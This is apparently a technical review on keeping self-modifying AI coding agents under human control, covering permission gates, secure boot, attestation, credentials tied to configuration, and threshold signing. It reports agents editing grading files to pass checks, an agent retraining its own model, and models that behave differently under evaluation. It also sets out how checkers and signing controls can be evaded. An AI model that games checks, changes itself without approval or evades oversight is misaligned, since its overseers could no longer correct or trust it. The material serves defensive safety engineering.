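Any update to the seed that grants a new permission needs the operator's signature, even if it also removes several others. The signature covers the old digest, the old and new seeds, the reason, the time and a number used only once, which prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. The agent may make an update without a signature if it only removes permissions.

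This would spare people from approving harmless restrictions, but an agent that wrongly gave up a permission could not take it back. For example, the coding agent might be misled by a document into believing that editing source code was dangerous. It would then give up its permission to edit and be useless until the operator signed a new seed. Wrongly losing a permission is safer than wrongly gaining one, but an attacker might still find it worth causing.

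### How the gate performed

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small open models, which had to repair faulty code until it passed a check. When the check kept failing, the models often tried to edit the file used to grade them. Without the gate, this happened in all 12 runs on each model's hardest task. With the gate, no forbidden edit went through. One model also solved an easier task honestly in 12 of 12 runs with the gate, up from 9 without it, but neither model could solve its hardest task with or without the gate.

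In a separate test of the checker itself, Qin and colleagues wrote 32 attacks and ran them against four checkers. Each attack combined one of four forbidden goals (changing the grading file, reading a secret, changing the policy or altering the log) with one of eight kinds of disguise, such as misleading labels or indirect routes to the same file.

| Checker | Attacks let through | Rate |
|---|---|---|
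| Blocks forbidden names and stated purposes | 24 of 32 | 0.75 |
| Searches for forbidden text anywhere in the action | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Works out in advance which file the action will reach | 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Also watches which files the action opens as it runs | 0 of 32 | 0.00 |

The steady improvement supports judging actions by their effects. The zero in the last row is less conclusive than it looks. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything an agent might try, 32 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. In fact, the attacks were eight disguises tried on four targets, and the people who wrote them also built the checker. The checker watches only files opened by the program itself, and would have to be extended to follow any other programs the first one starts.

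The theorem depends on a sound checker, and Qin and colleagues say they have not solved how to build one for open-ended actions such as shell commands and generated scripts. They add that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. The interpreter argument applies here too, because a tool that can run any program can produce effects that no checker can always predict. Monitoring the program as it runs removes some of the need for prediction, but only for effects that the checker can recognise. If the coding agent may edit source code, the gate may be unable to distinguish a sound repair from an edit that plants a security hole in a customer's product.

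### A narrower premise

An agent with a free-form, unlisted memory cannot meet the original premise of coverage, even with its permissions frozen. Freezing permissions replaces that premise with a narrower one, that the commitment covers everything that determines what the system is *permitted* to do. This supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent cannot gain authority without human approval. Its behaviour within that authority may still change without approval.

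Much of the drift that Shao and colleagues observed falls within that gap. The customer service agent had permission to grant refunds, so a gate would have let each one through unless the seed limited their number or value. In another test, a medical assistant had learned from its records that reassurance gets good feedback, and it advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A gate would have let that advice through too, because it involves no forbidden effect.

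A company can combine the two approaches by committing to more of the system than Qin and colleagues do. If the weights can change freely, an agent could retrain its own model, as Irregular's did, unless the operator had forbidden it to write to the weights. Committing to the weights and harness as well as the permissions would prevent this and leave only the memory free to change. The developers could then regularly repeat their safety tests with the current memory loaded, and keep dated copies of the memory so they can restore an earlier version along with the files.

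Such tests need difficult questions. Qin and colleagues gave 24 multiple-choice questions about proper conduct to two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both answered every question correctly, so the test could not distinguish the two models and would probably miss a subtle change within one of them.

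## From a recorded digest to a refusal to run

A commitment is just a record, whether it covers the whole agent or only its permissions. Suppose the developers publish the coding agent's approved digest on a public ledger, and the agent then loosens its own permissions file. The changed version will still run unless something compares its digest with the published one and refuses to start it, so enforcement depends on that refusal.

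The agent also has to be unable to change the program that does the comparing. If it is an ordinary script on the agent's server, an agent that can edit the permissions file can probably edit the script too. A second program could check the script, but then something would have to check the second program. Computer makers end this regress with hardware that starts the machine from code no software can rewrite.

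### Secure boot

In secure boot, each stage of a computer's start-up verifies the next before handing over control. For the coding agent's server, the full chain would look like this:

1. The processor runs a short program built permanently into the chip, which holds a public key or its digest.
2. That program verifies the signature on the bootloader, the software that loads the operating system.
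3. The bootloader verifies the operating system.
4. The operating system verifies the inference code and the harness.
5. The inference code checks the weights against the signed manifest and loads them.

If a signature is missing or wrong, the chain stops there. The loosened permissions file would fail at step 4, and the agent would not start until someone restored the approved file or signed the new one.

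Secure boot on ordinary computers usually ends with the operating system, so the company would have to add the last two steps itself. It would also have to prevent the agent from changing the list of accepted public keys, because an agent that could add its own key could sign its own versions. Signatures on old versions remain valid, so blocking those versions requires a separate safeguard, commonly a hardware version counter that can only go up.

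These checks happen at start-up. If the harness rereads its permissions file while running, an edit can take effect without going through any of the five steps. The harness therefore has to either verify the file every time it reads it or read it only once.

### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot records what started but doesn't block anything. The record is kept in a small register inside a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before each stage runs, the stage before it hashes the new software and sends the digest, called a measurement, to the chip. The chip then updates the register:

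new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement).

After three stages with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, a register that started at 0 holds

r₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃).

Software can add measurements to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. Suppose someone has altered the bootloader so that it reports false measurements for everything that follows. The unaltered program that ran before it has already measured the bootloader, and the bootloader cannot remove that entry. To disguise the change, an attacker would have to find a further measurement that brings the register to the expected value, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256.

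To make the record useful, the chip can hold a decryption key and release it only when the register has the approved value. If the company stores the weights encrypted under that key, altered software can still start but cannot decrypt them.

Remote attestation also lets another computer check the register. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, divides the roles in the usual way between an attester, which produces evidence about its own state, and a verifier, which judges that evidence. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the register value, and the verifier checks the signature, the number and the value. The random number prevents a changed machine from replaying a report from before the change.

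A changed machine might forward the question to an unchanged one and pass off the answer as its own. To prevent this, the signed report includes a public key whose private key stays inside the attested machine. The verifier then uses that public key to encrypt everything it sends, so only the machine that gave the answer can read it. The verifier also has to treat silence as a failure, or a changed machine could avoid the check by not replying.

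| Mechanism | Detects | Prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Software without a valid signature | That software from starting |
| Measured boot | Any change to the measured software, once someone compares the register with the approved value | Nothing alone; with a locked key, altered software from reading the weights |
| Attestation with a fresh challenge | The same changes, from a distance, and replayed reports | The changed machine from getting whatever the verifier withholds |

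None of these mechanisms detects a fault in approved software.

### Between the check and the use

Suppose the inference code hashes the weight files on Monday, finds a match, copies the weights into the graphics processors' memory and answers questions from that copy for a week. After the check, a program with write access to that memory could change the copy without touching the files. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It matters here because useful edits can be tiny. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model, for example, was only about 260 kilobytes.

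One part of the gap is easy to close. If the software hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file between the two reads. The software can prevent this by hashing the same bytes it loads into memory.

Mounting the weights folder as read-only makes the operating system reject any write to it. This takes almost no effort, but an administrator can undo it, and it doesn't protect the copy of the weights in memory.

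Block-by-block verification goes further by checking each small block of the disk against a Merkle tree whenever a program reads it, so a block altered after start-up fails at its next reading. Linux has a tool for this, dm-verity, which Android phones use. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, 140 gigabytes of weights make about 34 million blocks, and the tree takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model's size. Reading becomes somewhat slower, and every approved update needs a new tree. This protection, too, ends once the weights are in memory.

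In confidential computing, the processor isolates a virtual machine's memory so that neither the rest of the server nor its administrators can read or alter it. Recent graphics processors can join the protected area. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that NVIDIA's B300 chip kept 99.8% of its speed on matrix multiplication, but that a language model service built on such chips lost 13% to 27% of its throughput. A company that needed 100 of the chips without this protection would need 115 to 137 with it. NVIDIA, however, measured minimal overhead on the same type of chip during steady operation.

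Both results could be right. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, traced most of the performance loss to moving data between the protected virtual machine and the graphics processor. They found reloading saved work from an earlier conversation could take more than twice as long. A coding agent that keeps returning to long, half-finished jobs might therefore slow down more than NVIDIA's tests suggest.

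Confidential computing keeps outsiders away from the memory, but it doesn't restrict software inside the protected area. If the agent's tools run in the same virtual machine as the model, the agent is inside that area too. The company would have to put the tools on a separate machine, with access to the model only through questions and answers.

Repeated attestation alone would not detect a change to the weights after start-up, because nothing has updated the chip's register since then and it would return the same value. Trusted software would have to hash the weights in memory again before each report. That could take minutes each time, and with hourly checks, altered weights could still run for almost an hour.

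Another approach is to have a separate machine with the approved weights recompute a random sample of answers and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If it samples 1% of answers and the altered weights have changed k answers in total, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% after 100 changed answers and 99% after about 460. This adds only about 1% more computing, but the company has to keep the inputs and random settings for every answer, and it learns of the change only after the altered model has been in use. An edit that affected only a few rare questions could go undetected for a long time.

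A more drastic remedy is to build the weights into a chip's circuits during manufacture, so that no software could rewrite them, either on disk or in memory. In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced such a chip, with Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B built in. The main drawback is that an improved model requires a new chip, and Llama 3.1 8B was already about a year and a half old at the announcement. The design also accepts adapters, which have to sit in rewritable memory, so a company that wanted fixed behaviour would still have to control which adapters the chip loads. The harness and prompts would remain ordinary files.

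### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) place the refusal outside the AI. In their design, the AI can propose anything, but a separate device checks each command before it reaches the machinery. They argue that people are too slow to check commands themselves, because a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a movement, while a processor core can execute billions of instructions per second. People therefore write and sign the rules in advance, and the device applies them.

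The device runs a *rule-enforcement module*. An interpreter in the module translates rules from near-natural language into a formal version, and a rule engine applies them. The rules are deterministic and cannot use recursion, which makes it practical to test them thoroughly or verify them mathematically. In the main example, a self-driving car, the module controls the steering, motor and brakes, and the AI can only send it requests. If the AI requests a sharper turn than the rules allow at that speed, the module can substitute the sharpest permitted turn, do nothing, or return an error so that the AI tries again.

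One terminal signs the module's code and another signs its rules. Both stay offline, and are switched off when not in use. To approve new rules, a person plugs in a USB key containing a cryptographic chip. The terminal hashes the rules and sends the digest to the chip, which signs it without releasing the private key. Someone then copies the rules and signature to the car, where the module checks the signature and version number before accepting the update. The copying needs no secure connection, because any alteration would invalidate the signature. The design can also require signatures from several people. On the car, secure boot verifies the operating system and the module.

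Wang and colleagues consider three threats: honest mistakes by the AI, manipulation of the AI by outsiders, and deliberate attacks by the AI on the safeguard. They assume the attacker is an AI that seeks catastrophe, has "infinite intelligence", and knows the full design and source code of every component. They list nine ways the design might fail, from faults in the module to a leaked signing key, and argue that, under their assumptions, it prevents all nine.

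The prototype tests were much milder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to plan routes on grid maps with blocked squares. Each map size had ten random maps, and the model attempted each map ten times.

| Map | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module returned each illegal move to the model with an explanation until the model proposed a legal one. Some of the improvement therefore came from feedback and extra attempts, and a comparison with feedback alone would have shown how much. GPT-4o-mini's illegal moves were unintentional errors, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

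In other tests, Wang and colleagues altered the module's program file and its rules file, and Linux refused to run the altered program or open the altered rules. It also blocked a process called "malicious_ai" that they had set up to try to use the control port directly. These tests show that standard tools can enforce a signature check and reserve a port for one program, but they did not include an attempt to break into the operating system itself.

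### How far the guarantee reaches

Wang and colleagues support their claim with a formal proof. It rests on three assumptions about the setting: the AI runs on a separate device from the machinery it controls, it attacks only through software and networks, and people can write adequate rules. In simplified notation, the assumption about rules is that some set of rules q exists such that, for every command c and every situation s,

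rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s),

where "rectify" is the module's correction of the command. The proof then uses the signature checks to show that the module and rules actually running are the approved ones. It follows that every command reaching the machinery is acceptable. The reasoning works, but the assumption about rules supplies most of the conclusion.

That assumption is hard to meet for a car. A limit on sharp turns at high speed is usually sensible, but not when a sharp turn is the only way to avoid a child. Wang and colleagues reply that people can update the rules as they learn, and that whether the rules are complete is not a technical question. It is reasonable to leave the rules to people, but it means the proof does not establish that the car is safe.

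Excluding hardware attacks leaves out options a superintelligent attacker would probably consider, such as getting someone to open the device and rewire it. The nine attack paths also omit persuading an authorised person to sign a bad rule.

Wang and colleagues write that an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. Even within the assumptions, that is true only if no faster method exists, which nobody has proved for any practical signature scheme. The recent attack on HAWK shows that AI can find faster methods that people have missed. A large enough quantum computer could also break all the algorithms Wang and colleagues suggest (RSA-3072, Ed25519 and ECDSA). Post-quantum signatures would remove that known weakness, but their security also rests on unproved assumptions.

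The operating system is probably the weaker point. An attacker who can find every vulnerability will find those in a correctly signed copy of Linux. Wang and colleagues answer attacks on the operating system mainly with secure boot and integrity checks, which show that the system is the approved one but not that it is free of faults. An AI that can send the device a message exploiting such a fault may take control after every check has passed. The rule-enforcement module is small enough to verify thoroughly, but it runs on millions of lines of code that are not. A much smaller operating system with a mathematical proof of correctness would help.

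The design looks more convincing for a code commitment than for driving. A rule such as "load only weights whose digest has a valid, current signature" is short and exact, without the awkward exceptions that arise on the road. A separate device could enforce that rule without judging whether an action is safe, which is the hard part for a gate that classifies actions by their effects.

### Private Cloud Compute

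Apple has run a large service on similar principles since 2024. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run itself, it sends the request to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. The aim is privacy, so the suspected intruder is a hacker or an Apple employee, not the model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone decides which servers to trust:

1. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
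2. A server starts through secure boot, and its security chip attests to the software it has loaded.
3. The phone checks the server's hardware certificate and compares the attested measurements with the log.
4. If they match a logged release, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If not, it sends nothing.

The log alone would be only a record, like the digest on the ledger. The phone turns it into a barrier by ensuring that an unlisted server receives no requests it can read. An intruder on the server cannot reach the phone, which is outside the data centre. This barrier is narrower than a refusal to run, because an unlisted server can still start and do whatever its software allows.

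Apple also makes it harder for software to change between being checked and being run. The security chip loads a list of permitted programs that nothing can change while the server is running, and the system does not allow software to compile or inject new code. The model files have the same integrity protection as the system files on a Mac. Administrators have no remote command line, even during an outage. The server deletes each user's data after answering, so it keeps no memory that could change its behaviour from one request to the next.

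A coding agent could not work entirely under these conditions, because its job is to write and run new code. The company could put the model and harness on a locked server and have the agent run its tests on a separate machine that it may change freely.

The scheme requires considerable trust in Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The log makes a release harder to hide, but Apple decides what goes into it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, so phones may accept a release before outsiders can inspect it.

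Approved software has also had faults. MITRE's *CVE 2026 20685* (2026) lists one that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker in a privileged network position. Apple fixed it in a later release. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that a researcher earned a $150,000 bounty for exploiting a verification error at server start-up. Publishing the software lets outsiders look for such faults, but a faulty release's entry stays in the log, so phones also have to stop accepting that release.

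Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware where a chain of checks begins. With two, one vendor's stolen key or faulty chip is not enough to make the phone accept a false attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware in use. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

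### Credentials that lapse when the agent changes

The coding agent has to log in to other systems, such as the company's code repository, and those systems can refuse it access much as the iPhone refuses an unlisted server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials to its current configuration: a hash of the system prompt, the model's identifier, a digest of the tool list, and the state of the memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials, and the agent would need new authorisation.

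Suppose the coding agent installs a new tool. This changes the digest of its tool list, so its credential for the repository stops working and a developer has to decide whether the extended agent should have access. The agent can still run and damage files on its own machine, but it can no longer publish code under the old approval. To enforce this, the company needs to control only the repository, not the agent's machine.

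Surapani and colleagues present this as a research direction and have not built it, but related designs include some of its components. *Anumati* (2026), a scheme for recording an agent's consent to a service's policies, hashes the model's identifier, the tool list and settings such as the system prompt. If the hash changes, the policies must be evaluated again. In Ganesan's design, secure hardware holds a separate key for each service. In the cloud, the hardware releases keys only when the attested environment matches the expected measurement, and each credential lasts for one task. If the environment fails a repeat attestation, the credential is revoked. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation either.

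Many agents today use credentials with no such link. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. An agent that copied one of these credentials could change itself completely and keep its access. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by keeping the secrets on a separate gateway. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real secret only after authorising the request, so the agent never has a key to copy.

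The harness's digest has to come from attested hardware or from software outside the agent's control, because a changed harness that reports its own digest can go on reporting the old one. A model identifier is even weaker evidence than a self-reported digest, because it is only a name. When Irregular's agent retrained its own model, the new weights could have gone into service under the old name, and a credential tied to that name would have remained valid, whereas a digest of the weights would have changed. If another company hosts the model, the agent's own machine cannot compute that digest, so the host would have to attest to it.

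*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for new attestation whenever an agent or its underlying model changes, and for model developers to signal important changes such as further training. Developers can only signal changes they know about, so the measurements have to reveal any change the agent has made on its own.

Including the memory in the digest would bring back constant approvals, but leaving it out would let the agent's behaviour drift while its credentials stayed valid. Even a complete digest would not stop every misuse of access. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that attackers can inject instructions into a prompt, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model. If a web page tricks the coding agent into publishing a customer's data, the agent would still pass the repository's check, because it is unchanged and its credential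 is valid. A limit on what the credential permits might still block the action.

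## Who may sign, and what a signature shows about consent

Secure boot and attested credentials accept a new version of the coding agent if it has a valid approval. Both rely on the premises that an authorised developer gave that approval (custody) and knew what the new version would do (understanding). Either premise can be false while the other is true.

### Keeping the keys from the agent

If the developers kept their signing key in a file on the build server, an agent working on that server might copy it. A hardware key prevents copying, because the private key never leaves the chip that does the signing, but it can still be misused. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a break-in at the Linux company Red Hat in August 2008. Red Hat believed that its key was safe, because extracting it from the company's custom hardware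 required physical access. But the intruder used the signing system, without extracting the key, to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The paper therefore treats the ability to have any file signed as equivalent to holding the key.

Around the same time, an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a related Linux system. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on that server, where an intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have obtained.

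Wang and colleagues' design keeps the signing machine offline, which blocks remote use of the key. The agent may still have written the files that developers carry to that machine, so the machine should read and hash them without running them.

### Several signatures and one deception

A threshold scheme removes the reliance on a single key. Suppose the company has five keyholders and requires signatures from any three, and each key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands over some period, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets at least three keys, and can forge an approval, is

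10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Now add a 1% chance that one deception, such as a false description of an update, fools everyone who signs. The chance of a bad approval becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0012) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the deception, and extra signatures do little to reduce it. They also make it harder to approve anything. The last column of the table assumes that each keyholder is unavailable 10% of the time.

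| Signatures needed, out of five | Bad approval through stolen keys alone | Bad approval including the shared deception | Too few keyholders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 41% |

Going from three signatures to four barely changes the total risk, but it makes the company about nine times as likely to be unable to approve an urgent repair. Halving the chance of the deception would reduce the total risk far more, to about 0.6%. The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever a single shared cause is more likely than three separate thefts.

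Deception is one of several causes that can compromise multiple signatures at once. If three of the five keys are in the same safe, anyone who opens it can forge an approval, so the scheme is no safer than a single key. Samuel and colleagues warn small organisations about this. They also recommend generating keys with different software, since a flaw in one program could weaken every key it makes.

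Sigstore, the model-signing service, protects its own root of trust by requiring signatures from three of five keyholders. *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes the original 2021 plan, in which five people created their keys on hardware devices during a live broadcast. Two worked for Red Hat, and the others came from Google, New York University and Purdue University. An intruder with full control of Red Hat would therefore still have needed one more key. The plan called for publishing an updated root every four months and replacing keyholders after about a year and a half on average.

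### Surviving a stolen key

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that a software update system could keep working safely after an attacker had stolen some of its keys. Besides thresholds, it divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

- *Root* lists the keys and the threshold for every role.
- *Targets* approves files by listing their digests and lengths.
- *Release*, now called *snapshot*, states which versions of the signed lists belong together.
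- *Timestamp* frequently signs a short-lived statement of which release is the latest.

For the coding agent, a targets signature would approve a new harness. The release role would stop anyone from combining this month's weights with last year's permissions, and the timestamp role would stop the agent from hiding a newer version to keep an old one running. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker who can intercept update requests could do with each set of stolen keys.

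| Roles the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates for a limited time |
| Release | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp and release | Hide updates for a limited time, and combine files that never belonged together |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | All of the above |

This division makes some automation safe. A server can hold the timestamp key and sign with it every day, because nobody can approve anything with that key alone. Many projects will also automate the release key, which leaves the targets keys as the main obstacle to a malicious update. A company whose agent works on its servers should assume that the agent might reach any automated key, so it should reserve the targets and root keys for people and require several signatures for each role.

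All of TUF's signed lists expire, so an old permissions file eventually stops being valid even if nobody cancels it. A timestamp might last a day or two and a root list several years. Expiry depends on a correct clock, so an agent that could set its server's clock back could keep using an expired approval. Root keyholders can also revoke a key by signing a new list that omits it.

Revocation works only while the attacker has fewer root keys than the threshold. An attacker who reaches the threshold can sign a new list that names their own keys. The Update Framework specification says it is then safest to assume that attackers have taken over the affected machines, and that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

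The specification also lets each application decide how to respond when it cannot get updates. An ordinary program might reasonably keep running, but a restricted agent should probably stop, because the missing update could be the one that corrects it.

TUF mainly supports the custody premise. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes for managing its code are secure, so their design offers no protection against keyholders who willingly sign a bad update.

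### What Bybit's signers saw

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without stealing any signing keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the funds, and Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* explains that three of six signers had to approve each transaction.

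*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) draws on the forensic investigation to explain how the thieves got those approvals. They compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose website Bybit's signers used to review transactions, and altered the site's code. The site still worked normally for everyone else. Bybit's signers saw a routine internal transfer on the site, but their signing devices received a different request, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. Three authorised people approved this change of code with genuine keys. The signers had kept custody of their keys, and their signatures were bound to the exact request the devices received, but none of the three understood what they were approving because they all relied on the same altered website.

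The signers had a chance to notice the altered request on their hardware devices. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. Cyfrin reports that he checked the web address and the destination on the screen, but admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his device. Even a full check might not have revealed the change. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered requests would look on a typical device and found only slight differences, most of them in data that people cannot read. Some devices could not display the contents at all. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of the same unusual type a few weeks earlier, so even a signer who noticed the type might have thought it normal.

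Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers recompute the request's digest on a separate, secured computer and compare it character by character with the one on the signing device. It also suggests delaying large transfers so that someone can intervene. Trail of Bits published this four days after the theft and acknowledges that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from public facts. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can do only what the exchange needs. A device could then describe each request in words, because there would be only a few possible kinds.

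A developer who signs the root digest of a new version of the coding agent cannot tell from its 64 hexadecimal characters what the files contain, which is the same problem Bybit's signers faced. The offline signing machine should therefore recompute the digest from the files, compare the new manifest with the approved one, and list the differences in plain words, such as "weights unchanged, one tool added, payroll folder now open". Ordinary software can do this without AI. The signing machine and its display then become part of the trusted base.

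### A genuine signature on altered software

Signers can also review the right source code and still approve a harmful program. SolarWinds makes network management software called Orion. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), Russian intelligence broke into the company's network in September 2019 and first inserted test code. From February 2020, it put hidden code into a file that became part of Orion's updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intrusion came to light only after the security firm FireEye detected a break-in to its own systems in November 2020.

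CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* identifies the malicious tool that inserted the hidden code. The tool ran in SolarWinds' build environment, where the company turned its source code into a finished program. SolarWinds then signed the altered output, not the source code, with its legitimate certificate, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020). The company's developers could have read every line of their source code without finding the problem, because the tool inserted the hidden code during the build.

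A coding agent with access to the build server could exploit the same gap. One remedy is to have two people build the program separately and sign only if their digests match. *Decentralized Multi-Sig Signing* describes such a rule at StageX, a software distribution that requires at least two maintainers with independent build environments and keys. An attacker would have to subvert both environments and obtain both keys, or the two maintainers would have to collude. The rule would suit the agent's harness and inference code if their builds are exactly repeatable, but it would not work for weights, because training runs are not.

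### When the approved file stays the same

An approval can also become outdated even if the file the signer approved hasn't changed. Suppose a developer gives the coding agent standing permission to run a deployment script. The script uses another program to set up cloud servers according to configuration files that determine what the servers may do. If someone edits those files a week later, the script still matches the approved digest, but running it has a different effect.

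Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens. Hossen chose 20 public software repositories in which a file that someone might approve leads to other files. For each, Hossen traced the *authority set* by hand, meaning the approved file and all the others that determine what the run does. The sets contained 2 to 44 files. Hossen then examined up to 500 past changes in each repository, 5,251 in all.

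Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 (54.6%) left the main file untouched. A digest check on the main file would have missed all 296, which were ordinary edits with no attacker involved. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen selected repositories that split their instructions across files, so the result does not show how common the problem is in software generally.

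To show the consequences, Hossen edited local copies of two of the repositories. In one, the edit gave a cloud account write access to a storage area it could previously only read. In the other, a one-line edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check on the approved file.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the whole authority set A, the files that determine what the run does. Let S be the set of files the approval covers. Hossen calls the approval *sound* if S includes all of A, and *exact* if S equals A. A sound approval lapses whenever a file in A changes, and an exact one lapses only then. In the 20 repositories, about one change in ten would have required a new approval. Approving a complete snapshot of the repository is also sound and much simpler, but then every edit ends the approval, even a typo fix in the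 documentation.

For the coding agent's own parts, the signed manifest already works like a snapshot. Hossen's remedy matters most for standing permissions, because they cover files that the agent edits every day. It is hard to know which files belong to A. Hossen began with 30 candidate sets and, after checking them closely, left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and dropped 10, most of them because the set could not be completed. Hossen recommends taking the list of files from a source that the checking program can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, a reviewed manifest, or a rule that covers whole folders. Even a sound approval does not cover outside packages or the state of the cloud service, which need separate controls.

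### Approving weights that nobody can read

A reviewer can at least read a script and its configuration files, but a file of new weights contains billions of numbers, and reading them would not reveal whether the model had become less honest. The signer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a provenance record, evaluation results and a comparison with the previous version.

A provenance record shows how developers produced the weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a prototype called AICert that uses the same kind of security chip as measured boot. The chip measures the training machine's hardware and software, and the certificate ties the training code, settings and data to the weights they produced. Anyone with the data can hash it and check the hash against the certificate.

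Such a record could show that a training run had no unapproved step, including one inserted by the agent, but not what the model had learned. Harmful examples can look innocent, so Aguirre and Millet go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that the training introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). They acknowledge elsewhere that the project does not yet detect poisoned data or models. When they published the prototype, it worked only for further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it.

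Evaluation results are more direct evidence of behaviour. CoSAI suggests recording them as signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The signature prevents anyone from altering the score later, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the tester. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust its author less in future. That may work for a software publisher with a reputation to protect, but it is less reassuring if one bad approval could remove the company's control over its agent. At the very least, the tester should not be the agent or a program that the agent can edit.

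A truthfully reported score can still mislead because, as Aguirre and Millet point out, a developer can train a model on the test questions, and a model can behave well under evaluation and differently in use. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to behave this way.

In a behavioural comparison, developers give the old and new versions of a model the same prompts and look for differences. The signer then has to judge what has changed since the last approval, which is a narrower question than whether the new model is safe. When Irregular's agent retrained its own model, neither a provenance record nor a test of the translations would have revealed any weakening of the model's refusals. A behavioural comparison could have, but only if someone had thought to include dangerous requests among the prompts.

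Tests can easily miss a change that rarely affects behaviour. If the new version misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 37% chance of missing the problem, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. With 30,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%. If the misbehaviour depends on a secret phrase, random prompts may never trigger it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
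|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Which code, settings and data produced the weights | What the model learned from them |
| Evaluation results | How the model performed on particular tests | Behaviour that the tests do not cover, or that appears only outside them |
| Behavioural comparison | How the new version differs from the old one on particular prompts | Rare differences, and faults that both versions share |

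The three kinds of evidence are stronger together because they have different gaps, but none lets a signer understand new weights the way a programmer can understand a short script. For weights, understanding must therefore mean something weaker, which is that the signer knows how the company made the model, how it performed on stated tests and what risk remains, and accepts that risk. The approval should record which evidence the signer had, so that investigators can later tell a reasonable decision from a careless one.

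### Signing on the strength of a summary

A busy developer may approve a long update after reading only a summary written by an AI, possibly the same agent that wrote the update. Hossen's study offers some evidence on how much such a summary can differ from the update itself.

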